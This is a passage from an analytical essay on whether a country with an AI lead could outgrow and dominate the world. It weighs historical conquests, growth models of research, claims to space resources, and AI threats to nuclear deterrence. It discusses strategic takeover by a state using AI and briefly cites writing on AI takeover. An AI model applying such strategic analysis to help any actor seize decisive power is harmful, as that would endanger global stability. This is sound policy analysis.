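Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped but thinks people overstate its role in the fighting. Smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Pizarro was luckier, since the Incas were in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

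His best evidence is a case where disease and civil war played no part. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Maddison estimates that India's economy was then about 100 times the size of Portugal's. But Afonso wanted only to control trade from the ports, and he too had local allies. Afonso's success shows that a small state can seize valuable positions from much larger ones, but not that it can rule them.

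Disease probably helped Spain keep control more than it helped Spain win the first battles. Maddison estimates that Mexico's population fell from 7.5 million in 1500 to 2.5 million in 1600. In Peru, the Incas kept fighting for decades, and one of their rulers destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but Spain had full control by 1572. Spain held both countries until the 1820s.

Spain conquered two empires and took a great deal of silver, but this did not make it economically dominant. Its share of world output, excluding its colonies, was 1.8 percent in 1500, 2.1 percent in 1600 and 1.8 percent again in 1820.

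The role of allies is the part of this history most relevant to a leading country with AI. A leader smaller than the rest of the world combined could still win if the other countries distrusted one another more than they distrusted it. This would take good diplomacy and the luck of having divided rivals, two factors that growth equations leave out.

### The United States after 1945

The American rise is a stronger economic precedent than the British one, although Davidson does not use it. Maddison estimates that the United States produced 1.8 percent of world output in 1820 and 27.3 percent in 1950. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's therefore rose about 20-fold, which means its economy grew an average of 2.3 percentage points a year faster for 130 years.

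Most of this came from population growth. Births, immigration and the settlement of new territory raised the American population from 10 million to 152 million. Relative to the rest of the world, population rose about 6.6-fold and output per person about threefold. An AI economy would also grow by adding workers, though it would manufacture them, so the American case at least shows how far a country can pull ahead when its workforce grows unusually fast. The two world wars also increased the American lead by destroying much of what the other industrial countries had built. The American share was probably even higher in 1945, before Europe and Japan had rebuilt.

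The United States also had the only nuclear weapons in the world from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Few countries have ever had such large leads in output and weapons at the same time. In 1950 the American economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet one and produced more than three times as much per person. On Beckley's measure, the United States was nearly ten times as powerful.

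In 1948 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it still could not, or would not, force the Soviet Union to give up eastern Europe. When Soviet forces cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin that year, the United States responded by flying in food and coal. Its monopoly did not bring domination, partly because it had only about 50 nuclear bombs and partly because it was unwilling to use them for that purpose. The Soviet army was large enough to threaten western Europe in return, and the American public had just finished one world war and did not want to start another.

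Soviet spies helped end the monopoly after four years. The economic lead narrowed more slowly, and the American share of world output fell to 22.1 percent by 1973 and 21.4 percent by 2001. In 1950, output per person in the United States was more than twice western Europe's and five times Japan's. By 2001 it was about 1.5 times western Europe's and 1.4 times Japan's.

Some of this was ordinary catch-up growth, but the United States also encouraged it. The government gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, and it let European and Japanese companies sell in American markets and buy American technology. It cared more about having strong allies against the Soviet Union than about staying as far ahead of those allies as possible. A leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world after AGI would have to make the opposite choice. The precedent suggests that a hostile rival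 can push a leader to share technology with its allies even while denying it to its enemies.

### The 1991 Gulf War

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one of the largest armies in the world. An American-led coalition drove it out early the next year with six weeks of air attacks and a 100-hour ground campaign. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this war to show what a lead of a few decades in military technology can do. He writes that the coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition's advantages were guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which would have seemed magical to the Iraqis. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

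Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) argued that technology alone could not explain why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the 1991 Gulf War. United States Marines with tanks designed around 1960 also suffered very few losses. The Iraqis also made basic mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand did not stop American shells and made the tanks easier to find. They often failed to post lookouts, so American units surprised them.

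Biddle tested his explanation with computer simulations of 73 Easting, one of the war's tank battles. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and had warning of the attack, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans had the same weapons. He concluded that new technology and a large difference in skill had multiplied each other's effects. The technology made every mistake very damaging, but a more competent enemy would have made fewer mistakes.

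If Biddle is right, a technology lead of a few decades would help less against a skilled army than it did in the Gulf War, which would make that war a poor guide to one between the United States and China. But advanced AI might improve its owner's planning and training as well as its weapons, creating both of the advantages Biddle describes. His argument would then apply mainly to leads in ordinary weapons. Kokotajlo similarly concludes that Spanish steel and horses mattered more because the Spanish also had experience that their opponents lacked.

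The coalition led Iraq in both technology and economic size, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this war. The United States alone produced more than a fifth of world output, and Iraq produced far less than 1 percent. The war is also not evidence that winning battles brings lasting control. The coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American forces defeated his army again within weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents who had little advanced technology.

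### Where the comparisons with AI fail

No country in these cases outgrew the rest of the world. The largest share of world output in Maddison's tables is about a third, which India had 2,000 years ago and China had in 1820. China then lost a war to Britain within about 20 years. So there is no direct historical evidence about what a country with 60 or 90 percent of world output could do.

Europe as a whole comes closest. By Bairoch's figures, it produced 53 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1860 and 62 percent in 1900, and European states used this advantage to colonise most of Africa and much of Asia. But Europe was never a single country or alliance. In 1914 its states began using their industry to fight one another in the First World War, and by 1950 western Europe's share of world output had fallen from 33 percent to 26 percent. Davidson recognised that a bloc that pulled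 ahead with AI could divide in the same way.

Another difference is that Britain and the United States took a century or more to pull ahead, while the scenarios that worry Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner take months or years. It is unclear how much a slower pace helps rivals. A rival that has decades can copy the leader, build up its army and find allies, as the United States and Germany did while Britain led. But China also had decades after 1842 and fell further behind, so extra time helps a rival only if its institutions allow it to use that time.

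Earlier leaders outgrew other countries by one to three percentage points a year, but they could not build workers, so their growth rates are weak evidence of how large a future gap could be. But we also can't conclude from historical cases that faster growth will happen.

The Aztecs, the Incas, nineteenth-century China and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so they could not respond to defeat on the battlefield by threatening the attacker's cities. The Soviet Union was the only rival in these cases to acquire nuclear weapons, and after it did, no American lead in output or technology led to a direct war between the two countries. The easy victories therefore happened under conditions that do not hold between today's leading powers.

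The cases are also selected, since people who write about takeover choose famous conquests rather than failures. The United States, for example, lost the Vietnam War to a country that was far weaker on any measure of output, including Beckley's. Kokotajlo answers that he did not pick his cases for their success, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. That is a fair reply for the Americas in the sixteenth century, but it does not show how often a technological lead of that size succeeds elsewhere.

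### What each side takes from the record

Those who think AI could bring dominance draw two arguments from these cases. Davidson uses Britain to argue that a new technology can greatly raise one country's share of world output. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner use the wars to argue that a side with a modest lead in technology can defeat a much larger opponent. The second argument has better support. Britain's rise was slow and stopped below a tenth of world output, but small forces with better weapons defeated large empires several times, usually with the help of local allies or their opponents' mistakes.

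Sceptics point out that past leads were temporary. Other industrial countries caught up with Britain within about 50 years, Japan and western Europe later closed much of the gap with the United States, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. They can also note that the United States in 1945 had more of the advantages in Bostrom's definition than any country before it, yet did not dominate the world. Kokotajlo's side can reply that a lead does not have to last if the leader uses it quickly, since Cortés needed only two years to conquer the Aztecs. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a leading government would want to use its advantage that way, and the American case gives some reason to doubt that it would.

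The record lends some support to Davidson's claim that a country could fall far behind without any act of aggression. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. The rest of the world grew less than two percentage points a year faster than the EU, and no European government treated that growth as an attack. But the EU's output still rose during this period, and the share it lost went to many countries, including friendly ones. Governments might react differently if a single rival took all of that share within a few years.

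## How large and lasting a technology lead would a bigger economy buy?

In several of the wars that people cite as precedents for AI, the side with better technology beat the side with the larger economy. To dominate its rivals, a country that outgrew the rest of the world would therefore have to turn its extra output into better technology than theirs. Extra research brings diminishing returns, because research gets harder as technology advances. Economy-wide estimates imply that a country doing ten times as much research as its rival would end up with technology only about twice as good.

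### From output to technology

A richer country can pay for more researchers or, after AGI, for the chips to run AI researchers. It can also build more laboratories and prototypes, so its researchers can run more experiments. Its engineers learn from production too, since a company that has made a million robots knows more about making them cheaply than one that has made a thousand.

Davidson sketched a formula that combines these in the public exchange about his essay:

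g = (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β)

Its β and λ are unrelated to the ones in Sytsma's model.

- g is the yearly growth rate of technology.
- A is the level of technology, meaning how much a country can produce with given machines and workers.
- K is the physical capital a country produces in the period, which stands for its experiments and its experience of production.
- C is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
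- a and b are the weights of K and C, and add up to 1.
- λ measures how well research can run in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if it is lower, researchers duplicate some of one another's work.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

Davidson gave no values for the weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American research spending. With that weight, a country with ten times its rival's AI researchers but the same number of laboratories has five times the research effort. If the rival had ten times the laboratories, the leader would need 2.7 times the researchers to match its research effort.

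They use 0.75 for λ, which means that a hundred times as many researchers speed up the work about 30-fold. λ might be higher for AI. They cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which attributes about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession, but extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first.

The size of a technology lead follows from the formula. If S is research effort, K^a × C^b, the formula rearranges to A^β = S^λ / g. If technology improves at the same rate in both countries, g cancels out when the leader's equation is divided by the follower's. A leader with R times the follower's research effort therefore has technology R^(λ/β) times as good.

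Technology eventually grows at the same rate in both countries if their research effort grows at the same rate, even if one does much more research. The larger programme advances faster at first, but its problems then get harder, and its progress slows until it matches the smaller one's. Technology in both countries then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. A bigger economy therefore gives a country a technology lead, but that lead stops growing unless the leader's research effort keeps growing faster than the follower's.

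### How hard ideas are to find

The usual source for β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with progress in several industries and the American economy. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version, they calculated that the American economy had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

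In that version, β is 3.4 for the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a value of 3.1 from the published paper. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, the exponent λ/β is 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu used for research in their condition for accelerating growth. The table shows the formula's results for these values and for others from the 2017 version.

| What improves | β | Lead from 10 times the research | Lead from 100 times the research |
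|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, published value | 3.1 | 2.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
| American economy, 2017 value | 3.4 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Corn yields, two versions | 4.5 and 7.2 | 1.7-fold and 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold and 1.9-fold |
| Sales of American firms | 1.1 | 8-fold | 66-fold |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 10 billion-fold |

Allowing for duplicated work barely changes the first row. If λ is 0.75, the published estimate of β falls to 2.4, and the leads become 2.1-fold and 4.2-fold.

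The value for chips is low, at 0.2 (7 divided by 35), because chip density improved by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by only 7 percent a year. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while progress was only 1.5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues explain that companies kept expanding chip research because demand for better chips grew so fast.

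A 100,000-fold lead in chip density would not make a country's economy 100,000 times as productive, since most production also needs things that chips can't supply. Reaching that lead would also require the trend of the past 50 years to continue for another 17 doublings. But a leader whose growth depended mostly on computing could gain a much larger lead than the economy-wide estimate implies, at least for a while.

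*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review by Clancy published by the OECD, found that economists largely agree on the data, which show that constant research effort does not produce constant progress when progress is measured in a particular way. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, found the same pattern outside the United States.

The value of β is less certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two reviews that combined many earlier estimates. One found that a larger stock of ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find, which would mean a β well below 3 and a larger lead. The other found strongly diminishing returns to extra research effort, which would mean a lower λ and a smaller lead.

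The size of the lead also depends on why research productivity declined. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established firms may have shifted to "defensive" research that protects their market position, or that cuts in basic research may have made later work less productive. A leader that directed its own research could avoid some of these losses, so ten times the effort might produce more than a 2.1-fold lead.

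Learning from production would give a lead of similar size. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total installed capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve and a country had built ten times as many as its rival, the rival's robots would cost 2.1 times as much to make. The match with the research figure is a coincidence. The solar data might even support a steeper curve. Prices fell more than 200-fold while capacity grew roughly 100,000-fold, and at that rate the leader's cost advantage would be 2.9-fold. Davidson adds that a leader might learn more by building several generations of robots one after another than a rival learns by building the same number at once.

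### The lead that a given share of output would buy

Suppose every country spends the same fraction of its output on research, and the other countries share their results with one another but cannot copy the leader. With β at 3.1, a leader with 60 percent of world output would have technology only 14 percent better than theirs. At 90 percent its technology would be twice as good, and at 99 percent 4.4 times as good. If the others were five equal economies that kept their research from one another, a leader with 90 percent of world output would have technology 3.4 times as good as each of theirs.

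Better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) includes this effect as well as the direct contribution of existing knowledge to new ideas. Suppose two countries spend the same fraction of output on research, but one has ten times as many machines. If output equals machines multiplied by the level of technology, that country ends up with technology three times as good and output 30 times as large. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) predicts that AI will make research depend more on capital. This would strengthen the feedback between output and technology, because a country can use its output to build more capital.

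But the lead takes time to appear. If a country suddenly increased its research effort tenfold, its technology would start level with its rival's and at first improve ten times as fast. If research effort then grew by 4 percent a year in both countries, its technology would be about 1.45 times as good as its rival's after seven years, and twice as good only after 46. If effort grew by 31 percent a year in both, its technology would be about 1.45 times as good after 11 months and twice as good after six years.

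This delay matters in Davidson's scenario, where the leader's growth keeps accelerating. While the leader's technology is growing faster than the follower's, the lead is smaller than R^(λ/β). If the leader had 99 times the follower's research effort and its technology were improving ten times as fast, it would be 2.1 times as advanced as the follower, instead of 4.4 times.

### Converting the lead into years

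A 2.1-fold technology lead can mean decades or months, depending on how fast technology improves. The lead in years is the natural logarithm of 2.1, or 0.74, divided by the annual rate of progress. At 1 percent a year, the follower needs about 74 years to reach the leader's present level. At 10 percent it needs about seven years, and at 100 percent about nine months.

In the steady state, the lead in years is the time the follower's research effort takes to grow R-fold. It doesn't depend on β, so a lead in chips need not last longer than a lead in the economy as a whole. At chip density's historical growth rate of 35 percent a year, a 100,000-fold lead amounts to 33 years. A 2.1-fold lead in general technology, growing at 1.5 percent a year, amounts to about 50 years.

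MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to double every year for ten years. At that pace of progress, a 2.1-fold lead would last about six years. They also consider a much less favourable case, in which most remaining research has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do. In that case, even ten million times the effort would raise progress only from 1.5 percent to about 20 percent a year.

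In a war, the size of the lead may matter more than how long the rival needs to catch up. At the recent pace of 1.25 percent a year, a 2.1-fold lead represents about 59 years of progress, about twice the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thinks has sometimes been enough to take over the world. But A is an average for the whole economy, so a country could have much better factories without the particular weapons it needed.

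### What happens when technology stops improving

If technology has a ceiling, even a large lead is temporary, because the follower eventually reaches the ceiling too. With a 2.1-fold lead and progress of 10 percent a year, the follower gets there about seven years after the leader, or sooner if it can copy. A ceiling also limits the size of the lead. If chips can improve only another thousandfold, no amount of research could make any country's chips more than a thousand times better than today's.

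Nobody knows where these ceilings are, and some technologies would probably reach theirs long before others. Once two countries had equally good technology, their output would depend on how much energy and material each controlled. A leader with little land might then lose its economic lead as well.

There is still a lot of room for growth on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people produce only about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could provide 100 times as much energy as people use now. With today's panels, that would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, which is three times the world's known and estimated deposits, though the Earth's crust contains far more in low concentrations.

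Heat sets a firmer limit. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, they would warm the planet by about 25°C. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would increase it 100-fold in less than seven years and reach that limit less than six years later. After that, most of the remaining energy would be in space.

### Claiming what nobody owns

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that a leader could use its temporary lead to claim unowned resources, such as the high seas and, above all, solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that could harness all of the Sun's energy might increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Davidson thinks a country that controlled more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control everything beyond the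 solar system.

The effect on a country's share of world output depends on how countries divide these resources. If each can claim them in proportion to its output, a leader with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of the new resources, and its share does not change. But this division would make a temporary share permanent. In Davidson's example, the United States is far ahead in technology and produces 90 percent of world output. Its share would fall if it waited while others reached the same technological ceiling, but if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system first, it could keep its share even after they caught up.

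If the contest for space were winner-takes-all, a leader with 60 percent of output might get more than 90 percent of the resources, turning a modest lead into dominance. Davidson thinks it plausible that space works this way but leaves the question open.

Machines that build copies of themselves could produce such an outcome. Suppose two countries each send the same number of these machines into space, one country starts earlier, and both expand until they have used all the available resources. The leader's share depends only on its head start and on how fast the machines double in number.

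| Time for machines to double | Leader's share with a 6-month head start | Leader's share with a 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 80% |
| 3 months | 80% | 99.6% |
| 1 month | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The same arithmetic applies on Earth, but the leader there has to buy or conquer land that others already own. Nobody owns territory in space, so a short lead there could become permanent if other countries did not interfere.

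But a head start is not always enough. If the leader's machines doubled every year and it started two years early, a rival whose machines doubled every six months would catch up two years after it started. So the leader also has to keep its technology ahead while it expands. Metal shortages could slow it too, because the metals for solar collectors would have to come from the Moon, asteroids or planets, where nobody has built a mine or a factory.

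### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The United States, China and Russia have joined it. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a country could not avoid the ban by leaving the claim to a private firm.

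But the treaty lets every country explore and use space freely, and does not define how much use amounts to appropriation. A government could put billions of solar collectors into orbit around the Sun and say that it was using sunlight, not claiming territory. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own materials they extract in space, although it makes no claim to the asteroids or planets themselves. The treaty has no court or police force of its own, and a country can leave with one year's notice.

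MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a leader could exploit this kind of uncertainty. It could build huge solar farms in space or on the high seas, and others would find its physical presence there hard to challenge even if they disputed that it was legal. It could also use its temporary influence to rewrite international rules in its favour.

Davidson notes that other countries would have reason to resist a grab if they expected it to leave them at the leader's mercy. The leader might reassure them with a believable promise to respect their sovereignty. Other countries could also try to buy the AI and spacecraft they needed, but this would fail if the leader refused to sell its best technology to possible competitors, as Kokotajlo expected.

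### How strong is the first-mover advantage?

An episode of Forethought's podcast lists several physical reasons why arriving first in space could help. Good orbits are scarce, and an early start gives a country more chances to test and improve its equipment, including space robots. It could also begin building with material already in space, which saves the cost of launching it from Earth.

Some of these advantages would last longer than others. A rival could eventually develop equally good robots, but it couldn't use an orbit that the leader had already filled. This scarcity matters mainly near Earth, though, because there is far more room around the Sun. Mining in space could give a longer-lasting advantage, because a country that made most of its equipment there could expand without waiting for rocket launches from Earth.

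*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if AGI had not already determined who would dominate. It suggests that construction could begin in 10 to 35 years.

Davidson questioned how much outer space added to the argument. In the discussion under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, he guessed that a country could grow enough on Earth to gain a decisive advantage. The energy figures partly support him. In his example of a leader 14 years ahead, the leader's economy has to grow 128-fold. Even if machines became no more efficient, that would take only slightly more energy than solar panels on 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply. If he is right, space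 would matter mostly for whether the lead lasted.

Companies have begun planning for computing in orbit, but on a tiny scale compared with the Sun's output. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that in November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put satellites with its AI chips into an orbit with nearly constant sunlight. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 satellites operating.

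These projects are weak evidence that a race for solar energy has begun, because companies can still get more power on Earth. Forethought notes that manufacturers could expand turbine production, and that data centres could run on their own gas, solar panels and batteries, though at a higher cost. But a country could gain an early advantage if orbital computing paid for the development of cheaper rockets and better space robots.

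The podcast episode also discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and how the prospect of a space race might shape a bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happened. The two governments might find it easier to agree on how to divide space now, while neither knows who would win.

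## Would the lead bring military dominance over nuclear-armed rivals?

A country that had outgrown the rest of the world would still have to turn its output and technology into weapons and forces able to use them. Today this takes a long time even for a country with plenty of factories. China began testing two new fighter designs in December 2024, and the Pentagon thinks they could enter service by 2035, according to FlightGlobal. In the same report, the Pentagon estimates that the Chinese navy aims to build six aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*).

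### Turning output into armed forces

A leader with 90 percent of world output produces nine times as much as everyone else combined. If it spends 3 percent of its output on its military, the others have to spend 27 percent of theirs to match it. If its share is 99 percent, the same 3 percent is about three times the others' entire output, so they can't match it.

A larger military budget takes time to change the balance of power, because a rival's existing ships and aircraft last for decades. Fast growth would shorten this delay. When production doubles at a steady rate, a country makes as much during the latest doubling as in all the years before it. If production doubles every 30 years, half of all the equipment the country has ever made is less than 30 years old. If its arms industry doubled every year, roughly the pace Binder calculated for an automated economy, half would be less than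 a year old. Arsenals built before AGI would soon matter little, except for weapons so destructive that a few are enough.

AI might also make each weapon cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots. His evidence comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, and most of the work in both categories is desk work.

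Those figures alone support a smaller saving. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay the other 31 to 51 percent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale also expects parts to become cheaper. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand. His argument applies better to satellites and missiles than to warships, which need a lot of steel and welding.

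Training could become much faster, since an air force with one good AI pilot could copy it onto every aircraft, but testing and reorganisation might remain slow. Sam Winter-Levy, whose letter to Davidson raised the nuclear objection, argued in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that armed forces take much longer to test a technology and adapt their plans to it than engineers take to invent it.

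Kokotajlo expects the lead to turn into a military advantage quickly. In the public exchange about Davidson's essay, he wrote that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years in military terms. He asked readers to imagine Israel's armed forces fighting the American forces of half a century earlier. This assumes that factories, trials and training speed up as much as research does. If they sped up only tenfold while research sped up 100-fold, the leader would have designs 50 years ahead but only five years' worth of building, testing and training.

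### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that it has become much harder for rivals to keep up by stealing designs. They compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. They conclude that weapons became so much more complex between the two cases that the difficulty of copying them cancelled out the help imitators get from global trade and better communications.

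A country that steals a design still needs much of the industry that produced the original to copy it. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) describes how Soviet spies obtained the blueprints of the Concorde airliner, but Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce it. Much of the necessary knowledge is also never written down. In the 1990s the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident warheads and found that nobody could remake a material code-named Fogbank, which the United States had produced in the 1980s, because the people who knew how had retired or moved on. Recovering the method took more than a decade and $69 million.

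Small mistakes can ruin a modern weapon. Asked about stolen designs in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that impurities in turbine blades, slightly wrong cooling holes and badly tightened fasteners can be catastrophic. He cited China's jet engines as an example. China had worked on them since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

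That example is now out of date. *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West* (Wong, 2025) reports that China's newest stealth fighters are entering service with Chinese engines, less than ten years after Beijing set up a state company to develop them. Western officials and analysts say that spying and reverse engineering helped China close some of its gaps. The Gillis had allowed that some countries might catch up with time and effort, which in this case took about four decades.

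A follower that needed even four years to copy an engine would be at a serious disadvantage if the leader's weapons changed every year. But complexity would slow the leader too. A new weapon built from new parts can have as many small faults as a copy, and its designers have to find them by trial and error. AI could run more of the trials in simulation, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulation's model of the real materials.

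A follower can also defeat a weapon without copying it. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs a little over a million dollars at most, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that every country can use cheap weapons against expensive ones, and that China would not be building its own carriers if it thought missiles were enough. His reply is weakest for nuclear weapons, because a state can threaten a far richer enemy with 80-year-old technology.

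### The objection from nuclear deterrence

Winter-Levy argued in his letter to Davidson that before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended on its population and economy, because those determined the size and quality of its army. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack no longer depends on its population and economy in the same way. His examples were Russia and North Korea, which the United States cannot dominate despite its far larger economy.

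In his interview with Rodriguez, he explained this using an idea from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Between nuclear-armed states, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who is stronger than on who is more willing to risk nuclear war. A weaker state will usually risk more to protect its territory or government than a stronger one will risk to take them. He accepts that nuclear states still pressure and even fight one another, but he argues that there is a limit to what the stronger side can demand.

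*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, makes the detailed case. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither has reason to strike first. A version of the article carried by the Bulgarian news site Fakti describes three ways AI could end this situation. It could help a state find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or stop the missiles in flight.

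Davidson replied that the leader's technology would probably remove a rival's second-strike capability at some stage. He called this speculative, since it concerns technology near its physical limits, such as tiny machines that double in number every month. The claim is therefore hard to refute with evidence about present weapons, and Davidson has not shown which technology would remove that capability or how far ahead the leader would have to be.

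Others share his expectation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with superintelligent AI could neutralise its opponents at little expense or risk. One proponent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The paper points out that the doctrine assumes the state can keep its own AI under control.

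### Finding hidden weapons

Countries protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hiding and moving them. The United States, Russia and China keep some on submarines, and Britain keeps all of its weapons there. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

Submarines are the harder of the two to find. The search covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors. But Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that a defender could jam the sensors or play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers. He cited the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

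Pimpale thinks a country with a lead in AI could afford enough satellites and underwater drones to expose large numbers of submarines. Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident that it could retaliate if an enemy could reliably locate its submarines.

Missile trucks are more exposed, because spotting them in satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition AI already does well. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a follower could be years behind and still keep an attacker unsure where its missiles are.

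### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys that cost far less than interceptors, and AI would have to learn to recognise these decoys from the attackers' own tests, which they have a strong incentive to disguise.

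Money would be much less of an obstacle for a country that had outgrown the world. If American output grew a hundredfold from today's level of about $31 trillion a year, the country would produce $3.5 trillion worth of goods in about ten hours. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The table extends his example, assuming that both sides spend the same fraction of their output on the contest. In the last column, the follower sends ten decoys with each missile, each decoy costs a tenth as much as a missile, and the leader can't tell decoys from missiles.

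| Leader's share of world output | Cost of an interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors per target, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 million | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 99% | $10 million | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 90% | $1 million | 9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | $1 million | 99 | 18 |

At present costs, a leader with 90 percent of world output could not build even one interceptor for each missile. If costs fall tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, a leader with 99 percent could build 18 interceptors for every target, including decoys. Davidson's reply is therefore weak early in his scenario and becomes strong only near the end.

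The table overstates the leader's advantage in some ways. A frightened follower would spend a larger fraction of its output on arms than the leader would, and it already owns many missiles. Only some of the leader's orbiting interceptors would be close enough to reach a missile after launch. The follower could also bypass the missile defenses. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Winter-Levy thinks a desperate state might smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory.

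### Disrupting command

Cutting the link between a government and its nuclear forces would make the other two tasks easier, but the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit, and better AI would not change that.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. He thinks an attack on the networks might delay retaliation instead of preventing it, which could give the attacker time to find more weapons. Similarly, Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks AI that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could help an attacker confuse or slow them.

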